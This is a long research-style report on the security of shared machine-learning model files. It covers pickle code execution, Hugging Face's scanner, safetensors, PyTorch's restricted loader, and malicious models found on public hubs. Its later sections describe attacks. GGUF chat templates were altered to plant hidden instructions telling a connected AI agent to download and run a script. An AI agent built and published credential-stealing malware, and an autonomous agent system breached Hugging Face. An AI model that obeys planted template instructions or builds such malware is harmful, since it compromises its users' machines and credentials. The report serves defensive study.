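People can safely load a harmless model to see what happens. A researcher at the security company Checkmarx found Kilcher's model on Hugging Face, loaded it and was surprised when a browser opened. In Checkmarx's *The Hidden Supply Chain Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, published in November 2023, the researcher recommended Kilcher's video and explained how to make a similar version of the language model GPT-2. HiddenLayer's readers could watch a video of the ransomware, but could not safely run it on their own computers.

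Sonatype found a more realistic demonstration, a model called AvanModel, which a security researcher had uploaded to show how such attacks work. It can also endanger the people it was meant to teach, because loading it opens a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the user's computer. Hugging Face had marked the model as unsafe but, as with Kilcher's model, had not removed it.

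Rehberger, the Checkmarx researcher and the developer of picklescan all acted on at least one of the demonstrations, but they were security researchers or wrote security tools, so their responses are not evidence that machine learning researchers stopped loading strangers' pickles. The AI research group EleutherAI wrote in a later post about safetensors, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, that the weakness was widely known in computer security but "not common knowledge in the broader ML community".

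The difference remained in 2025. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes security awareness as still limited among practitioners and developers. A month earlier, the abstract for DEF CON's *Loading Models, Launching Shells* (2025) began, "Everyone knows not to trust pickle files", and advertised attacks on other formats, including ONNX.

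## Hub scanning, safetensors and PyTorch's restricted loader: what changed from 2022

In August 2022, ColdwaterQ said at DEF CON that little about pickle had changed in eleven years. By the end of October, Hugging Face had a scanner for uploaded models and a file format that could not hold code, and PyTorch's developers had written a loader that blocked functions it was not set up to allow. These measures could protect people who had never heard the warnings, but only where they applied automatically, which PyTorch's loader did not do until 2025.

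| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | PyTorch's developers receive two requests for a safer loader |
| 5 September 2022 | The first version of picklescan comes out |
| By 6 September 2022 | Hugging Face describes its scanner in its documentation |
| September 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors |
| October 2022 | PyTorch's developers add weights-only loading, off by default |
| 3 May 2023 | Trail of Bits delivers its final audit of safetensors |
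| 2024 | PyTorch 2.4 starts warning that the default will change |
| 29 January 2025 | PyTorch 2.6 makes weights-only loading the default |
| 26 January 2026 | Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library drops the option to save models as pickles |

The dates of PyTorch's early steps come from a timeline in conference slides on Black Hat's website. The two requests fell between Trail of Bits' private report in January 2021 and its public post in March, but nothing in the timeline connects them to the report or the post.

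### Hugging Face's scanner

Hugging Face runs two checks on the files that people upload. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, looks for known malware, and a new scan starts whenever someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Hugging Face acknowledges that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, so the second check reads each pickle's opcodes without running them and lists every function and class the file imports. The site displays this list beside the file and highlights imports that look suspicious.

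The list is useful because most model files import very little. Trail of Bits later examined 3,000 pickle files from the top repositories on Hugging Face and found that most used the same few imports, so the `eval` in Kilcher's model stands out. Scanners still miss some malicious files. Trail of Bits uploaded one to a test repository, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

Hugging Face told users that the scanner was "not 100% foolproof" and that they were still responsible for checking that a file was safe. It maintained its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it could, but it was not auditing the Python packages behind them. PyTorch's maintainers had put the same responsibility on users in 2021, but Hugging Face's users now had scan results to check, if they could interpret them.

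Interpreting a scan result could take a lot of work. Kellas and colleagues describe a model from flair, a text-analysis library, that had more than a million downloads and some imports that Hugging Face had highlighted as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, they reviewed its operations by hand and then read flair's source code to see whether those operations were expected, which few people would do before trying out a model.

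### What prompted the scanner

Kilcher's video, released on 2 September 2022, is unlikely to have prompted Hugging Face's scanning work. piwheels' *picklescan*, a list of the tool's releases, dates the first version to 5 September and the second to 6 September. The second version's PyPI page already cites Hugging Face's description of its scanner. For the video to be the cause, Hugging Face would have had to build and document the scanner within four days.

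Hugging Face evidently knew of the older warnings. Its page on pickle scanning recommends Sangaline's 2017 article, David Hamann's 2020 post and Fickling, but not Kilcher's video. picklescan's reading list at first omitted Trail of Bits' 2021 post but included it a day later.

Matthieu Maitre started picklescan, which Hugging Face describes as a partnership with Microsoft. Hugging Face had an internal tool that did the same job, so it joined Maitre's project instead of continuing alone. In *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face says it did this work because it had become a popular place to share models and wanted to protect its users.

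Another possible cause is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in August 2022. Hobbyists soon began sharing their own versions as pickled checkpoints. The timing fits, but neither Hugging Face's explanations nor picklescan's early page mentions Stable Diffusion, so its influence is a guess.

People who shared Stable Diffusion models did use the scanner's results. In *Automatic webui detects a pickle and don't loads it*, N75242 asked about a model that a popular hobbyist image-generation program had refused to load. The program already had its own check that rejected unfamiliar pickles. Someone replied that the check could be overridden because Hugging Face had given the file a "Safe" badge, and recommended a setting that turned the check off. N75242 was sure the model was fine but didn't want to "disable safety for all other models just in case".

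### Why Hugging Face did not ban pickle

Hugging Face discussed a ban in a post about its partnership with Wiz, a cloud security company. Wiz's researchers had used a pickle to run their own code inside Hugging Face's systems, revealing weaknesses that Hugging Face then fixed. The files Hugging Face hosted could therefore put its own systems at risk, much as Trail of Bits had suggested in 2021 might be true of Microsoft's Azure ML.

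Hugging Face considered banning pickle, doing nothing, or allowing it with scanning and warnings. It chose the third option "for now", because many people were familiar with pickle and used it for tests or other low-risk work. A ban would also have cut people off from models that existed in no other format.

The post also called open-source developers and large technology and security firms "largely silent" about solutions. That is too sweeping, since the same post credits Microsoft with picklescan and Trail of Bits with an audit, and PyTorch already had its restricted loader. But the loader was not yet the default, and Hugging Face had done much of the practical work.

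### How safetensors leaves out code

Nicolas Patry developed safetensors at Hugging Face to store only tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a model's weights. A file begins with a JSON header of at most 100 MB that describes each tensor, and the rest is the raw numbers.

EleutherAI gives an example that saves a tensor called "embeddings" with 10 rows and 100 columns of zeros. The header records the tensor's name, number type and shape, and where its data begins and ends. At four bytes per number, the data takes up 4,000 bytes. To load the tensor, the library reads the header, finds those 4,000 bytes and treats them as a 10-by-100 array.

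The safetensors library never imports or calls anything named in the file it loads. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes the format as having "no executable content". If an attacker wrote `os.system` in the header, the library would only create a tensor with that name. This protects users better than scanning does, because nobody has to decide which functions are dangerous.

Because of this restriction, a safetensors file cannot contain a whole model object, so the recipient has to get the model's structure from somewhere else, usually a library that already has the code. PyTorch's developers had long recommended saving weights separately for compatibility, so people who followed that advice had little to change.

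Safetensors was also faster. According to the library's documentation on Docs.rs, loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds, compared with ten minutes for ordinary PyTorch weights, partly because each processor could load just the tensors it needed. This speed gave researchers who didn't care about security a reason to switch, which earlier advice to avoid pickle had not done.

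Hugging Face later explained why it had not acted sooner in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), which calls the danger of pickle "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding" but says it would become unacceptable as sharing models became central to the field. Hugging Face built the replacement and was judging in hindsight, but its account suggests that at least some people knew about the risk and tolerated it.

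### The safetensors audit

Before making safetensors the default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted outside confirmation that it was safe, so they hired Trail of Bits. Two consultants reviewed the library from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Evan Sultanik, who had written the firm's 2021 post about pickle, co-wrote the report.

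The consultants looked for ways to run code or crash a program with a malicious file. They also checked whether the library validated its input, whether its tests covered malicious files, and whether the format's specification was clear enough for different programs to read a file the same way. They read the code by hand and ran automated tests. They reviewed one version of the library and did not review the models on Hugging Face or the programs that use them.

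They made ten findings:

| Severity | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | |
| Medium | 3 | Data allowed after the last tensor; size calculations that could overflow; too few tests with malicious input |
| Low | 3 | Unchecked tensor indexes; ambiguities in JSON; Python dependencies without fixed versions |
| Informational | 3 | Empty tensors; crashes on malformed JSON; unchecked special values such as infinity |
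| Undetermined | 1 | A PyTorch conversion utility that could run arbitrary code |

The extra data mattered because an attacker could append a second file to create a polyglot, a file that two programs might read as different models. EleutherAI reported that the developers had fixed this and gaps in the specification.

EleutherAI also wrote that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair summary of the format, but it leaves out the conversion utility. Converting an old PyTorch model normally means loading its pickle, so a malicious file can run code on the computer doing the conversion. Someone has to take that risk once, or use a restricted loader, before others can use the safetensors copy.

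Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that Hugging Face eventually replace the JSON header with a custom binary one, because programs handle some details of JSON, such as repeated names, differently. In 2021 Trail of Bits had proposed JSON as a safe way to store entire models. The two positions are compatible, since JSON prevents code from running but does not guarantee that every program reads a file identically. Hugging Face was still using a JSON header in April 2026.

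### Safetensors becomes the default

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in stages. Its Transformers library, which many people use to download models, already loaded safetensors files in preference to other formats if the user had installed the safetensors package. After the audit, Hugging Face planned to install the package automatically and then, some months later, to save new models in the format by default. It planned this delay because people with older versions of Transformers otherwise couldn't have loaded new models.

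Automation also produced most of the early safetensors files. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), 95.7% of adoptions came from Hugging Face's tool for converting existing PyTorch models. A safetensors copy of Kilcher's model was proposed in a similar way. The study found that 98.7% of repositories that used the tool kept their old PyTorch files.

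Most publishers had therefore accepted a conversion to safetensors but kept the pickle file. This helped people whose software could not read safetensors, but any program that did not look for safetensors first could still load the pickle. Hugging Face removed one source of new pickle files in version 5 of Transformers (2026), which no longer has an option to save models in that format.

### How weights-only loading works

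PyTorch's developers instead let people keep their existing files. Their new loader still reads pickles but allows only what a file of weights normally needs. According to PyTorch's description of the change, it originally allowed basic Python values such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage.

The loader differs mainly in how it handles GLOBAL. It looks up the function named in the file in a fixed table, rather than importing any function the file names, and stops with an error if the name is missing. A file that names `eval` therefore fails before it can call anything. In Debian's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, a copy of the loader from PyTorch 1.13.1, the table also includes the functions that rebuild tensors. The loader limits other opcodes too. APPEND, for example, works only on lists.

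Slaviero and ColdwaterQ had both advised against this kind of filter. Hugging Face had also considered a custom unpickler, but cited an exploit from a hacking contest and concluded that "this won't work".

The filter that Slaviero escaped permitted some of Python's general-purpose functions. PyTorch's developers had an easier problem because they could exclude such functions, which a file of weights doesn't need.

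The sceptics were right that such a loader is hard to perfect. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a way to bypass the restriction and run code in all PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-24747, describes a memory error that could also allow code to run in versions before 2.10.

### From an option to the default

In 2022 users had to know about weights-only loading and turn it on, either in each call to `torch.load` or through a setting for the whole program. It therefore did little for people who did not know that loading a model could run code. The request in issue 52181 was for a safe default, but PyTorch's developers had so far added only the safe loader.

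PyTorch began warning users about the coming change in version 2.4. In the warning, which it also used in its own code review, PyTorch explained that a malicious pickle could execute code and advised users to set `weights_only=True` for any file they did not fully control. The developer at Lincoln Loop had asked for this kind of warning in Python itself.

PyTorch (2025) released version 2.6 on 29 January 2025 and called the new default "an important security improvement". The release came almost four years after the requests for a safer loader and just over two years after the option appeared. In their earlier announcement, PyTorch's developers said they were changing the default because pickle is unsafe, and cited a recent case in which a ByteDance intern had put malicious code into model checkpoints. They expected the change to improve safety "incrementally".

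They also knew it would break programs. Files containing only ordinary tensors would load as before, but models saved whole would fail, as would some files with NumPy arrays or specialized tensors. A user can add the missing classes or functions to the permitted list, and the error message includes instructions. For an old file that contains a whole model, PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off. That is reasonable for a file the user created, but it removes the protection if the file came from a stranger.

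Some libraries disabled weights-only loading for all their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair's developers did this because their models needed functions outside PyTorch's list of allowed ones. Someone who loads a model through flair may still get the old, unrestricted loading without being told, even with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch.

PyTorch's developers have since changed the default for PyTorch Hub as well. Until version 2.11, released in 2026, the Hub's loading function ran code from an unfamiliar repository after showing only a warning. It now prompts the user to confirm first, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*. Users must still judge for themselves whether to trust the publisher.

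### How much pickle remained in 2025

Kellas and colleagues provide the best measurements of the effects of these changes. They measured popular Hugging Face repositories ten times between January 2023 and March 2025, and the 44.9% figure comes from the last measurement. The number of repositories that qualified as popular grew from 2,296 to 16,661 over that period.

Repositories with only pickle files were downloaded 400 million times a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors files another 1.7 billion times. The larger figure is hard to interpret because recent versions of Transformers would normally download the safetensors copy. Downloads of repositories with pickles were still increasing more than two years after safetensors came out.

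The researchers then tested whether PyTorch's restricted loader could handle the models that had no safe copy. They took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and could examine 1,426 of them. They used Fickling to list the functions that each file needed, without loading the models, and compared these with PyTorch's permitted list. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that the loader would block. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times that month.

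The other 84.6% needed nothing outside the list, so the safe default would have loaded most of these popular models without extra work from users. That makes the long wait harder to justify on grounds of compatibility. But PyTorch's developers also had to consider private files, and the checkpoints researchers keep to themselves may contain more unusual objects than the models they publish.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for models that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. It analyzes the source code of the library that made a model, such as flair, to determine which functions a genuine model of that type could need. When someone loads a file, PickleBall permits only those functions. It replaces any other function the file references with a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if code tries to use that placeholder.

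In a test on 336 models, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 of the 51 harmless models PickleBall could not load were YOLO models, which detect objects in images. Some of these need general-purpose Python functions that an attacker could also use, so a simple list of functions cannot separate harmless models from malicious ones.

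### Newer figures

Qin and colleagues also examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickles in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers included NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, whose most popular pickle-based model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The 44.9% and 9.3% figures for pickle's share aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a fall of that size in a year. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, including those from before safetensors existed, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. Kellas and colleagues also identified formats by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked files that had no scan result and excluded 580 that turned out not to need pickle. The newer figure does suggest that most people publishing popular models now avoid pickle,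 and that many of the remaining pickle files are old.

Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in the newer sample. It had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues treated all 21 files marked unsafe as harmless in their tests. They also found that picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. That rate is probably too high for Hugging Face as a whole, because the 706 consisted of those 21 files and 685 for which Hugging Face had no valid result. The researchers were also promoting their own scanner. Even so, users who see caution labels on a third of pickle files have little reason to treat any one label as an emergency.

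Many programmers do not appear to act on the labels. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public GitHub code for 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged on Hugging Face, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and some projects may have adopted a model before anyone flagged it.

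Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included verifying where a model came from or checking it before loading. Programmers often accepted the library's default settings, and some turned protections off. Changing the default in `torch.load` therefore matters more for programmers like these than adding another label to a web page.

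A new default applies only to users who upgrade. In January 2026 the developers of Transformers fixed a function that could still run code from a malicious checkpoint if the user had a version of PyTorch older than 2.6. The function restores the random number generator's state when training resumes. Transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* notes that every other `torch.load()` call in the same file already used the restricted loader.

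Some users cannot upgrade. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a programmer who had to stay on version 2.1.2 reported a series of errors after trying to fix CVE-2025-32434 by copying in ten later changes. Someone replied that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!"

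## Malicious model files found in public repositories

Until late 2022, warnings about model files were based on demonstrations. On 20 December that year, HiddenLayer reported three malicious pickle files that it believed attackers had made. Security companies have since found well over a hundred more malicious files, but most were researchers' tests or had no known victims. The clearest cases of harm are an intern's sabotage of model training at ByteDance in 2024 and a cryptocurrency-mining campaign on Hugging Face in autumn 2026. Neither depended on a pickled model from a stranger, the danger that Trail of Bits and Kilcher had described.

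### Three pickles from 2022

HiddenLayer had published its ransomware demonstration two weeks earlier, and several people then asked whether it had seen attackers use pickle to spread malware. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) describes three examples, all of which ran on Windows:

| First seen in 2022 | What the pickle started | What was known about the server it contacted |
|---|---|---|
| January | A small program that fetches Cobalt Strike | Several threat-tracking services had linked it to Cobalt Strike |
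| July | Another small program of the Cobalt Strike type | It was on a list of servers that probably ran Mythic |
| Mid-November | A Metasploit program that gives an outsider control of the computer | It had controlled Cobalt Strike infections as late as October |

Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic are tools that security testers use to take over computers. Criminals use them too, so their presence does not show who made the pickles. HiddenLayer relied instead on the server addresses, which other malware had also used. This suggested to the company that the pickles did not come from legitimate research or a security test.

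This is reasonable evidence of hostile intent but not proof, because a tester can rent a server that a criminal used earlier. HiddenLayer also pointed to a watermark in a copy of Cobalt Strike that the January server had once hosted, but the company associated that watermark with many groups, so it cannot be used to identify a single group.

HiddenLayer could not connect the pickles to a victim, and acknowledged that it lacked "enough contextual information" to be sure anyone had used them in a real attack. It still wrote that they "definitively prove" that adversaries were looking into this method, but they prove this only if adversaries made them.

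The three files were probably not models. HiddenLayer published the files' opcodes with the payloads shortened. Each pickle imports `exec`, calls it with the text of a program and stops. They contain no weights, and loading one would return only `None`. The November file was called favicon.ico, the usual name for the small icon in a browser tab. Whoever made these files may have chosen pickle simply because antivirus programs were bad at reading it.

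HiddenLayer wrote that people had uploaded the pickles to "public repositories" but did not name any. It may have meant model hubs, but it could also have meant VirusTotal, since HiddenLayer found its next examples there. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can submit a file for many antivirus programs to check.

The Mythic module that puts an agent into a pickled model does not explain the three files either. ColdwaterQ released it in August 2022, after the January and July pickles appeared, and the November pickle used Metasploit. HiddenLayer noted that criminals as well as testers used Mythic, including in a 2022 campaign against government institutions in Pakistan and Turkey, but it reported no attack that used the pickle module.

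### Real models, but probably tests

HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) describes three malicious files from VirusTotal that were real PyTorch models. Someone in Taiwan submitted two of them less than six minutes apart on 17 November 2022. Each of the two had two layers and opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the computer. But one connected back to the computer it was running on, and the other to an address that works only inside a private network. HiddenLayer thought these two files were probably part of a security test but could not rule out a targeted attack.

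Someone uploaded the third model on 4 February 2023, apparently from Singapore. Its author had hidden a program in the weights of one layer, as HiddenLayer had done with the ransomware, but this program only displayed a message that the computer was compromised. The author had finished it about half an hour before the upload, so HiddenLayer suspected that someone was testing whether antivirus programs would catch it. None of the programs on VirusTotal flagged any of the three models.

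Weeks later, the data analysis company Splunk tried to measure the risk on Hugging Face. In *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, Fetterman found that pickles, including PyTorch files, made up 83.5% of the model files there in late March 2023. Fetterman searched a sample of more than 800 files for imports that an attacker might use, found 39, and concluded that fewer than 1% of files were risky.

The published numbers do not support that conclusion. Fetterman counted risky imports, not the files that contained them. If each of the 39 imports came from a different file, nearly 5% of the sample was risky. For the share to be below 1%, all 39 would have to come from about eight files. The search also included `getattr`, a general-purpose Python function that has harmless uses. Fetterman said that a risky import did not mean the author was malicious, and found "no strong evidence" that anyone was attacking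 people through shared models.

### JFrog's hundred models

In February 2024 the software company JFrog reported that it had found about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads" on Hugging Face. But JFrog also acknowledged in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers or from people seeking rewards for finding flaws. One payload opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog had uploaded its own model to show that it could get code past Hugging Face's scanner.

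*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), HITB's excerpt from an Ars Technica news report, gives a much smaller number. JFrog's researchers told the reporter by email that ten of the models were "truly malicious", meaning that they compromised the user's security when loaded. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that about 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell. That would be about 20 models, twice as many as the "truly malicious" ones. Some of those shells may have connected to nowhere useful, like the two on VirusTotal.

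The model that worried JFrog most came from a new user called baller423. It opened a reverse shell to a real internet address and worked on Windows as well as Linux and Mac computers. There are several signs that researchers made it:

- The address belonged to KREONET, a network for research and education in South Korea.
- After the model disappeared, JFrog found the same code, with a different address, under another account. This model was called baller13, a name similar to that of the deleted user, and its page told people not to download it.
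- JFrog connected a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake passwords and a data scientist's usual programs, to the other end. The connection closed after a day, and nobody had sent a command.

The request not to download the model is the strongest evidence that a researcher uploaded it, since an attacker would want downloads. The address is weaker evidence, because criminals also break into university computers and work from there. The lack of activity on the honeypot could mean that nobody was watching the connection or that someone recognized the trap. JFrog objected that even a researcher should not publish a working exploit that connects to a real address. Anyone who loaded the model gave an unknown person control of their computer, whatever that person intended.

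JFrog also reported that several users had complained to Hugging Face about another model from the second account, and that Hugging Face had blocked it. JFrog took the complaints as a sign that these users were victims, but the complaints alone do not show that anyone loaded the model, because a user could also complain after reading a scan result or examining the file.

### Sabotage inside ByteDance

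The first case with confirmed harm came from inside a company. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed on 19 October that he had interfered with his team's model training. According to Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, he used malicious code.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Rumors put it at tens of millions of dollars, and the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) gave a figure of $10 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance called both the rumored losses and a claim that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors exaggerated. It added that its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* reports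 that the company later sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. A court need not accept that amount as the company's loss.

The role of model files is less well established than the sabotage. The claim that the intern used checkpoints comes from an anonymous accusation that circulated online. It alleged that he had put code in checkpoints to get into colleagues' machines and stop their programs, and had also altered their weights. PyTorch's maintainers cited the case in November 2024 to show why they were changing the default in `torch.load`.

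If that is true, the case resembles ColdwaterQ's example of an attacker who changes the models on a team's shared drive. People load a colleague's checkpoint without inspecting it because they trust the colleague. Weights-only loading could have blocked code hidden in a checkpoint, so the case was a good reason to make it the default. But the accusation also said that the intern had changed PyTorch's source code on the company's machines. Someone who can do that can also remove the restriction, so the safer default might not have stopped this attacker.

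### Small pickles with no known victims

Early in 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two PyTorch models on Hugging Face containing code that opened a remote connection. The code in one first checked which operating system it was on, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

Hugging Face's scanner, picklescan, missed both models. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* gives two likely reasons: the files used an unusual form of compression, and their pickles were broken. picklescan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python executes each opcode as it reads it, so a payload near the start can run before Python reaches the broken part.

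Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than part of an active attack. The firm reported them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them quickly, and picklescan's developers improved its handling of broken pickles.

The security company Rapid7 found files that look more hostile. *From .pth to p0wned* describes an account that had uploaded several pickles as .pth files. Loading one of them downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. The outsider would have used VShell, originally a tool for security testers, which suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have since used. The server was hidden behind a service that made its owner harder to trace.

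Rapid7 gives sizes for three of the pickles. They were between 495 and 1,583 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model, and Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about them. Rapid7 reported no victims, and attackers could have used the files to store malware for an attack that began elsewhere. Rapid7 also wrote that earlier malicious pickles carrying Cobalt Strike and Metasploit "often masquerade as legitimate ML models". If it meant the three that HiddenLayer reported in 2022, their contents do not support that description.

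*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), a post on a personal site, describes a malicious pickle that its writer found on 30 March 2026. The pickle was in a repository labelled as Qwen2, a popular language model, but the repository held only a 10.2 KB file that opened a reverse shell. People or programs had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not yet finished. The account's name included "TestingSpace", so this may have been another test, but the scan results could not have shown that.

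### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Attackers could also avoid pickle by persuading people to run an ordinary program. In May 2026 someone copied the page of a genuine OpenAI release called Privacy Filter and published it as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a Python script that installed an information-stealing program on Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the repository, but only after it had reached the site's trending list. Trail of Bits had warned in 2021 that attackers could imitate the names of popular models. This attacker did so, but put the malicious code in a separate script that users ran themselves.

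A similar attack can run without the user starting a separate script. The Transformers library's `trust_remote_code` setting lets it run Python files that come with a model. Some new or unusual models need this because the library doesn't yet have code for their structure. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this setting and PyTorch Hub's equivalent as a critical security concern. Safetensors and weights-only loading don't protect a user who has turned on `trust_remote_code`, because they restrict only the file that holds the weights.

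From September 2026 an attacker used this setting to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who ran models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular one contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of Linux and removed any other mining programs. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

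This campaign did real harm. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened.

Hugging Face's scanners missed the campaign because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was ordinary Python. Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

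JFrog reported another campaign on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent published a fake language model whose accompanying Python files stole passwords and keys. The agent also put the same code in two pickle files, but PyTorch's new default would have blocked those.

The agent tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, and the code posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which contained no weights or pickles and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The code was supposed to send stolen data to repositories on Hugging Face, but JFrog found no data there from a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

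An intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 using a malicious dataset rather than a model file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Both the disclosure and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) report no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models.

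### A trojan stored in a GGUF file

GGUF is a format for running language models on a personal computer with programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama. Unlike a pickle, a GGUF file doesn't normally run code when loaded. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two ways attackers had used the format despite this. Düzgün scanned Hugging Face on behalf of the security project Malspark on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models.

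An account called Mir2k had published two of the files with a Windows trojan added after the model's data, in a part of the file that programs loading GGUF files don't read. The trojan could not start itself. But a GGUF file also contains a chat template, a short set of rules for turning a conversation into the text given to the model. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user copied and ran it.

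The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no trojan. When a user typed a certain phrase, the models' templates added a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the user had connected the model to an agent with permission to run commands.

Trail of Bits found in its 2023 audit that the safetensors library accepted files with extra data at the end, which the library now rejects. A safetensors model can still come with a malicious chat template in a separate file. The security company Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that chat templates in GGUF files could carry hidden instructions, sixteen months before Düzgün found attackers using them.

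Düzgün's scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 public repositories. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that only 226,310 of those repositories contained GGUF files. The rate among them was about one in 45,000. This is not the rate of malicious models in general, because the five were all GGUF models and Hugging Face had already disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days earlier.

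### Downloads and victims

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the figure behind it is 2,428 downloads. Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so fewer people could have been affected. One person can download a model several times, and security researchers and automated programs also download models.

Most people who downloaded these models may have escaped harm. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that told users how to start it. After that date, users still had to run the command, and nobody has published a count of those who did.

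An attacker can inflate a model's download count to make the model look popular. The fake Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer found that this number may have been artificial, according to Claw Times. Most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated.

The mining campaign's repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from one repository, but Pluto Security saw only nine machines mining. Nine is a minimum, because the researchers could not see every infected machine. The $5,000 in the wallet is better evidence of harm than the download count, although some of it could have come from machines that the attacker infected in other ways.

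Download counts can also miss some of the people affected. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories by 29 November, but an identical copy of one malicious file was still available from Ollama's model collection, with 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't delete the copies already on people's computers. A public hub's count would not include the ByteDance team, because the sabotage took place on the company's machines.

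## How the cases compare and which explanations fit them

The main warnings reached different people, and the fixes ranged from changing one setting to replacing a file format. In every case, nobody knew of a malicious file that had harmed a model user.

| Warning | Audience | Who could fix the problem | Cost of the fix | Known victims among model users | Response | Months until a default changed |
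|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaviero's talk, August 2011 | Penetration testers and web developers | Python's developers, or the developers of each program | Low for a website, which could switch to JSON | None | Python left pickle as it was | No change |
| scikit-learn's manual, 2014 | People learning to save models | scikit-learn's developers | High, because the models are Python objects | None | The manual warned about pickle and still taught it | No change |
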